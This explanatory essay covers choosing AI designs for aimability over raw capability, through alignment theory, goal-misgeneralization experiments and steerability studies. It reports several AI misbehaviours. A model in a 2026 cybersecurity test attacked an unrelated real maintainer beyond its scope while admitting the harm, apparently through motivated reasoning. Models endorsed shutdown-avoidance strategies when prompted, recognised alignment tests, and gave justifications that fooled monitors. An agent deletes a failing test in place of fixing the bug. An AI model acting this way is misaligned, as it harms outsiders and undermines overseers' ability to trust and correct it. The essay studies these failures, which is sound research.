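# Choosing AI Architectures for Aimability over Capability

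## What is being chosen, and where the proposal came from

Choosing AI architectures for aimability over capability is a proposal about how researchers should pick methods for building artificial intelligence. An AI system's architecture consists of its components, how information flows between them, and which parts come from training. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whatever its users want from it. Aimability is how reliably developers can set what a system pursues and have it keep pursuing that as conditions change. A capable system may not be aimable. For example, it may write excellent software but delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug in a situation its developers never tried.

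Researchers have mostly picked methods by capability, because the design that scores best on current tasks attracts funding and students. Supporters of the proposal consider this dangerous once systems become powerful, and would give up some performance for a design that developers can aim. Critics doubt that the trade is necessary, that the supposedly safer designs are safer, or that any field could stick to such a choice while its rivals did not. The idea goes back to *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Neural networks were then one technique among several, but they now underlie nearly every leading system, so what began as advice about what to build next has become an argument against the dominant method.

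### How current systems get their behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Its basic unit, loosely modelled on a brain cell, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a setting called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep learning" refers to networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The edge detector forms in the weights during training because it helps the model do its task, without any programmer writing it.

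What it helps with depends on the training objective, a formula that turns the network's behaviour on some data into a single number. Where a low number is good, engineers call it the loss, and they reduce it by gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the rule is

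$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$

where the gradient ∇L is the list of those sensitivities, one for each weight. The rule refers to the loss and to nothing else. If two settings of the weights reach the same loss by quite different inner workings, the objective does not distinguish between them. (In practice gradient descent does favour some solutions over others, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.) Engineers speak of end-to-end training when they adjust a whole system at once to improve its final results, with no constraint on how the inner steps work. Much of the dispute over aimability is about this practice.

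A language model gets its weights in stages. In pretraining, engineers take a vast body of text and train the network to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss for a passage is

$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$

which is a sum of penalties, one per token, each small when the network gave a high probability to the token that really came next. A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any text plausibly, a doctor's letter or a scam email alike.

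Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a person or a program scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can often check the result. State of AI's *2025 report launch* (2025) points out that this advantage does not automatically extend to open-ended judgement, where people may disagree about what counts as a correct or useful answer. For example, a developer who wants to train a system to be honest has no set of correct answers to check it against.

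The transformer is an architecture that engineers can train on any of these objectives. Its distinctive part is attention, in which the network computes how relevant the other tokens in view are to each token and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "the nurse gave the patient her coat", for example, the network's internal description of "her" can draw on both "nurse" and "patient". A language model writes by producing one token, adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text.

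### Four levels of choice

People who disagree about "architectures" often mean different things by the word. A developer can choose at four levels, and a hospital that wanted software to recommend drug doses would face choices at all four.

The broadest choice is the paradigm, a family of architectures and training methods that a research community develops together. For example, a hospital could use symbolic AI, by asking pharmacologists to write down rules, or deep learning, by training a neural network on past patient records.

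A team that settles on deep learning still has to pick an architecture. A single transformer could compute a drug dose directly from the patient's record. Alternatively, one network could estimate how well the kidneys are working and another could compute the dose from that estimate, so a doctor could read the estimate and dispute it.

The training objective is a separate decision, because the same architecture could be trained on different objectives. Rewarding the network for matching the doses that doctors prescribed gives an imitation of those doctors, mistakes included. Rewarding it for good blood results a week later might give better doses than the doctors chose, or it might give doses that improve the blood results while harming the patient in a way nobody measured.

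The final choice is the software built around the trained model, which can be changed without changing the model's weights. The hospital could let the model enter prescriptions directly, or it could send each one to a pharmacist and reject any dose above a fixed maximum.

These choices differ greatly in how hard they are to undo. A programmer can rewrite the surrounding software in days, while a new objective requires more training. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so trying a new architecture at that scale risks a lot of money. A new paradigm would also mean replacing tools and expertise that researchers have built up over a generation. A proposal to choose for aimability is therefore easy or very expensive to carry out depending on the level it changes, and the easier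 changes may not address the problem.

### What dominates in December 2026

The leading combination is currently a transformer-based language model that developers train further with reinforcement learning and run as an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that most state-of-the-art general-purpose models are transformers. Earlier gains came largely from making these models bigger, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers have also built engineering systems specifically for reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites separate systems for training agents that use tools, agents that control devices, and agents that act over many turns.

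*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook from October, describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that wraps around the model. It assembles the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task, looping through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, with no person steering each step. It is a much larger version of the surrounding software in the hospital example. The boundary between levels is not perfectly clean, because a harness may also use reinforcement learning to adapt the agent's behavior in response to feedback on its actions.

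The combination works and has improved quickly. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on real-world tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%, and agents handling cybersecurity problems went from solving 15% of them in 2024 to 93%. Anyone who proposes a different design for the sake of aimability has to match this performance or persuade people to accept a less capable system.

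### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His earlier monograph, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. The chapter added a judgment on the methods other people were using.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of the chapter, notes that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Similarly, civil engineers need one bridge that they can say will carry 30-ton vehicles, with a safety margin, rather than a way to predict whether any given structure will. The corresponding task for AI is to find a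 particular powerful design "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted". The draft already emphasizes selection, since on this view safety comes largely from which design the builders pick.

He then defines what a design has to get right. A passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive. Yudkowsky calls the region of possible futures towards which a system steers its target. When a system is cleverer than its builders, they cannot foresee its moves, and knowledge of the target is what they have left. So a great deal hangs on whether they can set the target and whether it stays put. (Nate Soares, also of MIRI, would later describe this as making cognition aimable.)

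Yudkowsky judged that two techniques of the time fell short of that standard. Neural networks are opaque, so users don't know how a network reaches its decisions and can't easily find out. Evolutionary programming, which produces programs by random variation and selection, does not precisely preserve its target. The resulting code does what its makers asked most of the time, under the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else.

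To show why opacity matters, he retells a story that he warns may be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network correctly sorted another 100 photographs that it had not been trained on, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. More than one function fits the same data, and a test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot show which one the network has learned. An AI that grows more powerful faces a far larger change than a change in the weather, because it gains options that it never had while its developers could still correct it.

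In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that designers build the result in as the machines' basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might behave well in the laboratory and later, with enough power, fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In the email exchange *Re: Two draft papers*, he defended the objection as a problem general to supervised learning and reinforcement, and complained that one can always appeal to some unspecified "different algorithm" that escapes it. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated no general problem and was relying on primitive networks, which fail trivially because they cannot tell a human from a smiley. Hibbard was right that weak classifiers prove little about strong ones, and today's image models do not confuse people with cartoons. But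 the problem can still arise with better classifiers if two targets coincide throughout training and diverge afterwards.

The chapter also argues that Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI with specified, benevolent motivations, is "not a module you can instantly invent" when the need arises and then add to a finished design. He compares this to the Y2K bug, where programmers failed to foresee a later requirement and the repair was very expensive. The outcome he feared most was a collection of mature, powerful, public techniques that combine into an unfriendly AI but cannot produce a friendly one without redoing three decades of work. He thought that growing computer power makes this more likely, because it lets people build AI with less understanding of how it works but does not help them aim it.

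How strict the standard is depends on an assumption about self-improvement. The chapter considers it prudent to assume that an AI might rewrite its own code and become vastly more capable in a short time, after which nobody could correct it. Its target would then have to stay exactly the same through every rewrite. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might verify changes to itself much as engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors. They guide a theorem-prover through a formal proof that the chip is correct, and a simple program checks every step. He does not develop the idea, though MIRI's 2018 research programme was still looking for foundations that would make AI easier to align. If progress is gradual and people can still notice and fix mistakes, a system could fall well short of provable stability and still be aimable enough.

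In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant named Jacob doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety research people have done, the later in the pipeline they can add the results. By then, the field's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had already presented the opposite view. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the textbook as reporting Yudkowsky's position that designers should build friendliness in from the start.

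The chapter has aged unevenly. It compared the early hope that layered networks trained by gradient methods would be "intelligent" to alchemy, but such networks went on to produce the most capable systems in existence. It did allow that enough hardware could substitute for understanding. Its complaint about opacity has held up better, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. A catalogue of mature, powerful techniques did arrive, built on one of the two methods the chapter had singled out. But opacity alone does not establish that those techniques cannot produce an aimable system. A network nobody understands might have an excellent target, though its builders would be in a poor position to know.

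The chapter offers little on how to get a field to change course. It distinguishes local strategies, which one group can carry out, from majoritarian ones, which need a broad movement, and unanimous ones, which a single defector can ruin. Yudkowsky focused on local strategies, in which someone gets Friendly AI right before anyone builds AI to a lower standard, and he thought a hundred million dollars of funding was far easier to get than global political change. At 2026 prices, that sum would not pay for one leading system, so a small group with a better idea now has to persuade the organisations that own the computers or manage without those computers.

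The proposal raises two separate questions. Should a field choose its methods by aimability, given what it might have to give up and how hard it is to tell which designs are more aimable? And can it do so when the people who would have to make the choice are competing with one another?

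## What makes an AI system aimable

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In MIRI's 2023 post *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition…”*, Nate Soares wrote that most of the problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all. People disagree about values and struggle to write them down, but on this view choosing a goal is the smaller part of the problem. A developer who wanted an AI only to make diamonds would be almost as stuck as one who wanted it to make the world better.

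### Goal slots and diamonds

Soares's reason is that he expects the first powerful artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" of makeshift parts, with no distinct part that holds the goal while the rest works to achieve it. If a system had such a part, which he calls a "goal slot", developers could put an objective there and the system would plan to achieve it. Without one, the system's eventual behavior depends on how it settles conflicts among its parts as it reflects on itself. Similarly, someone who loves animals but eats meat might notice the conflict and either give up meat or decide that animals matter less than they had thought, and even a close friend could struggle to predict which.

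Soares wrote the post to correct readers who thought he meant that practical AIs will come with goal slots and that the challenge is to fill them correctly. He thinks that building anything close to a goal slot that stays stable while the system reflects would itself take a mastery of cognition. He considers researchers very unlikely to reach that mastery by pursuing whatever method produces a mind, and thinks they would have to select for methods that are "more legible and aimable". He also guesses that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would eventually organize itself around a particular goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

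The post states these beliefs without arguing for them, and they aren't obviously right. Very capable people still have conflicting goals, so greater ability doesn't always remove such conflicts (although people can't rewrite their own brains). A tangled system might also respond to correction well enough to be safe, if people can correct it many times.

MIRI researchers use a thought experiment to separate the problem of pointing from the problem of values. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a website of explanations that Yudkowsky helped to found, asks for a description of a program that would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program may run on an impossibly large computer, so weak hardware is no excuse. Diamond is the goal because people can define it crisply. A carbon atom counts while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. If $\tau_c(h)$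 is the time that carbon atom c spends in that state over a whole history h of the universe, the program's score is

$U(h) = \sum_c \tau_c(h)$

Arbital's entry calls the problem extremely hard, even though it doesn't require settling what happiness or fairness means. The program has to find carbon atoms in its own model of the world, which it may build from concepts its programmers never had. If it discovered a better physics in which atoms were not basic objects, the definition would not specify which patterns in the new physics count as carbon. The program also has to keep its goal when it rewrites itself or builds other agents, and to recognise that its own hardware is part of the world it acts on. Arbital describes an easier version in which the computer sits outside the world and never has to reason about itself. This removes most of the difficulties except finding the carbon, but the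 entry lists it as unsolved too.

Soares complains that people answer the puzzle with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Such methods would not show how to build a system that cleanly pursues one thing. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that getting an AI to pursue diamonds is much easier than getting it to pursue what people really care about. If the commenter is right, the puzzle is a poor first step, but Soares's main claim gets stronger, because the complexity of human values would add little to the difficulty.

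### Range, cost and stability

A perfect diamond maximizer is too strict a standard for comparing designs that people might build, so it helps to break aimability into three parts. A design can do well on one part and badly on another. Range is the set of objectives that developers can give a system. Resources are the data, computing power and expert time needed to set an objective or change it later. Stability is how well the system keeps pursuing the objective in new situations, as it becomes more capable, and when it reasons about its own goals.

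Changing the objective of a traditional chess engine takes very little work. The engine searches through possible sequences of moves and uses an evaluation function to score the resulting positions, for example by giving nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. A programmer can make it play to lose its pieces by flipping the sign of the function, without changing the search code. A faster computer then makes the engine better at pursuing the new objective without changing that objective. This is about as close to a goal slot as ordinary software gets, and some designs for planning systems are meant to keep the objective similarly separate. But the engine can be given only a very narrow range of objectives. The function can only reward things that show up on the board, so a programmer can't use it to make the engine keep a discouraged child interested in chess. The engine also never reasons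 about itself, so its stability hasn't been tested under the hardest conditions.

A human employee is almost the reverse. An employer can set nearly any objective in a sentence, and a good employee fills in what the sentence left out. A pharmacist whose manager asks for faster service will still not dispense a lethal dose. But employees have goals of their own, and more power can lead them to act on those goals. A bookkeeper who was honest under a strict auditor may start stealing after a promotion to a job without one. Audits, courts and the limited damage one person can do keep this risk manageable. These limits would be much weaker for a system more capable than everyone around it, so "as trustworthy as a good employee" may be too low a standard for such a system.

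### A learner with the wrong goal

A system trained by reinforcement learning may learn the wrong objective if pursuing it earned the same reward during training as pursuing the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

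"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent had kept its skills and lost the objective. To make that distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through:

$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$

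The agent probability $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the trajectory if the system is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards with more weight on those that are more plausible beforehand. The device probability $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability of the same trajectory if the system is a device d that isn't optimizing anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, so that pursuit of some goal explains the behaviour better than aimlessness does.

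In a second experiment, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from the training process and was not chosen by anyone. The researchers also examined the CoinRun agent and found that the component for choosing moves and the component for predicting reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Even this small system had no single goal, as Soares would expect.

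The problem was fairly easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information and generalized to the intended goal.

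These results are encouraging about stability when developers know what the system might confuse with their objective. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had created the confusion themselves. Nobody has a list of the possible confusions for a general-purpose assistant, and a developer who finds one late may need to retrain the system. In the 2023 experiment, training the standard agent on a single simple game took 200 million steps of play.

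### Measuring how well instructions steer a language model

Language models look far more aimable than game-playing agents, because a user can set almost any objective by typing it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested how closely the results match the request. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured four attributes by fixed rules: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. With each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, every text becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. If the original is at $z_0$, the user wants $z^*$ and the model produces $\hat{z}$, the steering error is the distance

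$\lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert_2$

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is error along the direction the user asked for, where the output goes too far or not far enough. Side effects are changes in directions the user did not ask for. If someone asks for a more formal letter and gets one that is formal enough but twice as long, the error is entirely a side effect.

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, sampled evenly so that rare requests, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as common ones. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the main comparison, had a median error of 0.452, against 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Bigger models were better at making changes of the right size, but they still caused side effects. On a scale from 0 (no side effects) to 1 (only side effects), the best Llama model scored 0.718. Rewording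 the prompt did not help, but generating many rewrites and keeping the closest did, though this took a lot of compute. On a simpler version with two attributes, reinforcement learning did about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, but side effects remained.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The attributes also tend to occur together in ordinary writing, where formal prose is often harder to read, so some users would not mind the side effects. Still, the test separately measures whether a model delivers what the user asked for and whether it changes something the user wanted left alone, which a single score for following instructions would not distinguish.

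*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested how prompts affect instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would adopt similar means, such as avoiding shutdown, because those means serve almost any goal. Hoscilowicz gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios designed to bring out such behaviour and added one of two short endings to each prompt. The first encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the second required it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct model proposed or endorsed instrumental-convergence strategies in 81.69% of its valid answers with the first ending and 2.82% with the second.

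The raw pretrained version of the same model only fell from 60.00% to 25.35%, so training after pretraining seems to have made it easier to steer. The larger model was also no harder to steer than a smaller one. It did slightly better, 2.82% against 4.23%, but the difference is about one answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into gaps that small. The comparison is fairly weak evidence against the view that more capability automatically means less control, since both models are small and the experiment scored single written answers, with nothing at stake and no long task under way.

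### Knowing an aim and pursuing it

An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's answers can diverge from its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test.

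UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines the incident as a failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. It reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated, so the attack may have been an honest mistake. If so, better information should have stopped it.

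The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested this by replaying the incident in simulation. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model carry on with the task or asked it directly about the situation.

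After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 in place. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. So a plain order worked far better than the facts that should have made the order unnecessary, and it still wasn't fully reliable. (Developers would normally put such an order in the instructions to the model instead of a progress summary, where it might carry more weight.)

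Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

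Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training. If they are right, the failure resembles the one in CoinRun, with models pursuing task completion as the CoinRun agent pursued the right-hand wall.

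The researchers also ran a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, while the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models' aims had improved or only their ability to recognise a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

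All of this took place in cybersecurity exercises, and the models' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Still, the gap between their answers and their actions matters a lot when judging a design. Asking a model about its instructions tests whether it understands them. To find out whether it pursues them, a developer has to watch it work on a long, difficult task that offers an easy way to cheat, preferably without the model realising it is being tested.

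### What aimability is not

Interpretability is how well people can explain what happens inside a system. It helps with aiming because a developer who can see the wrong objective forming can try to correct it. But a team might understand exactly why a network makes bad loan decisions and still have no way to fix them without breaking something else. Conversely, a developer might find by trial and error a training method that reliably sets a model's objective, without knowing why it works.

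Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a system's visible reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Some researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text partly for this reason. A monitor can catch a badly aimed system before it does damage, but monitoring does not change what the system pursues, and such a system may be harder to monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning justified its actions so well.

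Corrigibility is readiness to accept correction, including being switched off. It can conflict with stability. A perfect diamond maximizer would keep its goal in all circumstances and resist anyone who tried to change it, because a new goal would mean fewer diamonds. Its developers would effectively get one chance to set the goal, because changing it afterwards would be extremely hard. If they doubt their first attempt, they need a system whose stable objective includes letting them revise that objective. A system that always stopped on request would be corrigible, but it would not be very aimable if nobody could get it to do the right thing once it started again.

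Aimability also differs from having good values. An aimable system pursues the goals its developers set, which might be cruel. A system could also have excellent values by luck, which its developers could not count on repeating. The word "alignment" blurs these differences. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ways researchers use it: for systems that do the tasks people give them, for systems that don't worsen harmful trends in society, and for advanced systems that don't optimize for outcomes people would hate. They argue that progress on one can hurt another. For example, making a model hallucinate less would make it more reliable at its tasks, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object because a better-informed model could deceive its overseers more effectively.

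### Who gets to aim

If people can set what a powerful system pursues, some of them will choose something terrible. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents with broad rather than specialised abilities, could be catastrophic. They also argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. Such misuse includes seizures of power. Someone planning a coup needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but would not need them if machines could do the work and pursued whatever goals their owner set.

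One reply is that a system can be easy for the right people to aim and hard for everyone else. Hoscilowicz calls these authorized and unauthorized steerability. They are hard to separate in current models, because the short prompt ending that suppressed bad behaviour had a counterpart that brought it out. They are hardest to separate when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then train the refusals away. Researchers have proposed deleting dangerous knowledge from models, or releasing weights that stop working properly when someone retrains them, but Hoscilowicz regards unauthorized steering of capable open models as an unsolved problem. The only widely used protection is to keep the weights private and let people use the model through the developer's servers. That makes tampering much harder, though users can still try to manipulate the model with prompts.

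Poor aimability may also give less protection against misuse than it seems to. Making systems harder to aim could hurt careful users more than malicious ones, because a criminal who wants to cause chaos can tolerate side effects that a hospital can't. A system can also do harm that nobody wanted, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked an outsider.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some approaches to alignment need not, in principle, increase misuse risk. For instance, a developer could build a system that refuses certain objectives from everyone, including the developer. This would deliberately narrow the range of objectives the system accepts. It would also depend on stability, because a refusal that fails under pressure is of little use. The developer would therefore still need to aim the system well for this safeguard to work.

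These replies are weakest when the system's rightful owner misuses it. Jha and colleagues count harm by "powerful or malicious actors" as malicious use. A government that ordered its own AI to help cancel an election would be an authorized user in Hoscilowicz's sense, so protection against outsiders would not stop it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that robustness, methods for controlling AI and "especially good governance" seem essential. Someone who fears such a government more than a system nobody controls has a coherent reason to oppose making AI more aimable, at least until courts or legislatures have some say over what the most powerful systems are set to do.

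## Whether a capable system can be made aimable afterwards

People who want aimable systems can choose a design for its aimability at the start, or take whichever design performs best and try to make it aimable later. The second approach would let the field avoid a difficult change of methods, so choosing designs for aimability makes sense only if the second approach doesn't work well enough.

The case for selecting early rests on five claims:

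1. Some designs are more aimable than others that are equally capable.
2. Once a less aimable design has become powerful, developers can't cheaply make it as aimable as the better one.
3. Researchers can tell which design is more aimable before it becomes powerful.
4. An aimable design can become capable enough to matter.
5. The people who build AI can move to that design even though they compete with one another.

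The case needs all five. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole case would have about a 17% chance. They aren't fully independent, though. For instance, companies are less likely to switch to a design if nobody can show that it is more aimable. Even a modest chance of averting a catastrophe can justify a good deal of research. But proving that neural networks are opaque, for example, would establish only a small part of the case.

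MIRI and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about whether a system can be made aimable after it is capable. Christiano is an alignment researcher who worked with MIRI on logic and probability and later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Christiano and MIRI

In 2017, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described the disagreement between Paul Christiano and MIRI. She calls an AI "messy" if it comes from gradient descent or brute-force search, and "principled" if its builders derived it from a theory of good reasoning, like Bayesian probability theory. Christiano wanted to align messy systems, while MIRI wanted to develop principled ones.

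On Taylor's account, they agreed about the danger. Both thought that a very intelligent system could have a silly goal, such as making paperclips, and that advanced systems would by default gather resources and deceive their operators. Both also thought that maximizing a naive objective gives bizarre results, and that patching one such failure leaves the underlying problem to cause others. So Christiano wanted to find a general method rather than build something unsafe and fix its faults as they turned up.

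MIRI's hope is easiest to see in a game-playing program. The minimax algorithm gives each position s a value by looking ahead to the player's possible moves a and the opponent's possible replies b:

$v(s) = \max_a \min_b v(s_{a,b})$

A game-playing program can pick the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's most damaging reply. A person could plan a game in the same way, so the programmers know why the program prefers one move to another. MIRI wanted a similar account of intelligence in general, and thought mainstream research was unlikely to supply it. For example, a neural network trained to guess whether mathematical statements are true may guess well without its engineers learning how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it can't yet prove. They would still have to work out how the network makes its guesses.

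Yudkowsky thought a safe overall design could include some opaque components. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked about putting an opaque vision system into a friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that if the learning algorithm was well understood and the component supplied beliefs without making decisions. Similarly, if a program checks every proof, it hardly matters how the proof was found, provided that the process isn't a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about starting with a collection of opaque parts and trying to add a safe design afterwards.

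Christiano worked with messy systems partly for practical reasons. He argued that safety researchers are too small a share of AI researchers to be likely to out-invent everyone else, so an aligned system will probably fall behind unless it uses the best available technology. He also suspected that good reasoning is as messy as biology and that machines have to learn it. If gradient descent works by finding weights that score well on a proxy for competence, he would use it to find weights that score well on a proxy for both competence and alignment.

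Christiano proposed deriving the alignment score from careful oversight of a small sample of the system's decisions. If a system makes one decision a second and its overseers check one in 86,400, they can spend a full day on each check. AI systems they have already aligned can help with the checking, which lets them work up to more capable systems. But a sample drawn from ordinary use may contain no sign of a fault that appears only in extraordinary circumstances. Christiano recognised a version of this problem, noting that if someone can tell the training cases apart from the cases a system meets later, no statistical guarantee carries over without further assumptions.

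Jacob Steinhardt, who doubted in the 2013 conversation that safety had to come first, thought that building it in from the ground up needs the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone has to persuade developers to do it. A method that works on existing systems is harder to invent but easier to spread.

### One good design or a recipe for all of them

Taylor noticed that the two sides had set themselves logically different tasks. In its most ambitious form, Christiano's was to find a transformation T that works on every powerful AI:

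$\exists T\ \forall A:\ T(A) \text{ is aligned and about as capable as } A$

MIRI needed only one example:

$\exists A:\ A \text{ is aligned and capable enough}$

Applying Christiano's transformation to a powerful system would also produce MIRI's example, but MIRI's example would not provide the transformation. A single powerful design that resists alignment would be enough to make a universal method fail, while MIRI could avoid that design. Taylor thought this would probably be the reason if Christiano's approach failed. She was still somewhat optimistic about it, and pessimistic about the alternatives, because she expected a failed attempt to reveal a clear obstruction that researchers could use to choose an easier problem.

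The asymmetry is little evidence of which task is easier in practice. It is much easier to be confident that a good design exists than to find it. MIRI had to find one among an enormous number of possible designs and then make it powerful, whereas Christiano could take powerful systems from the rest of the field.

Christiano also asked for less than the formula suggests. When the computer engineer Wei Dai pressed him in the comments to be exact, he explained that he wanted a recipe for each research programme that might produce powerful AI. The recipe would use the programme's hardware, network designs and training algorithms to build a benign system that could compete with the programme's own. By "benign" he meant that the system isn't actively working towards something bad, though it could still make mistakes. "Afterwards" therefore means after the field has settled on its methods, and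 nobody has to fix a finished system that already has the wrong goal.

Christiano hoped that the extra work would grow more slowly than the programme itself. If n is the effort that went into the programme and f(n) is the extra effort that alignment takes, he wanted

$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{f(n)}{n} = 0$

If aligning a system took the square root of the effort spent building it, a programme of 10,000 person-years would need another 100 for alignment, or 1%. A programme a hundred times larger would need another 1,000, or 0.1%. Alignment would then take a smaller share of the effort as AI programmes grew, and there would be little reason to give up performance for a different design.

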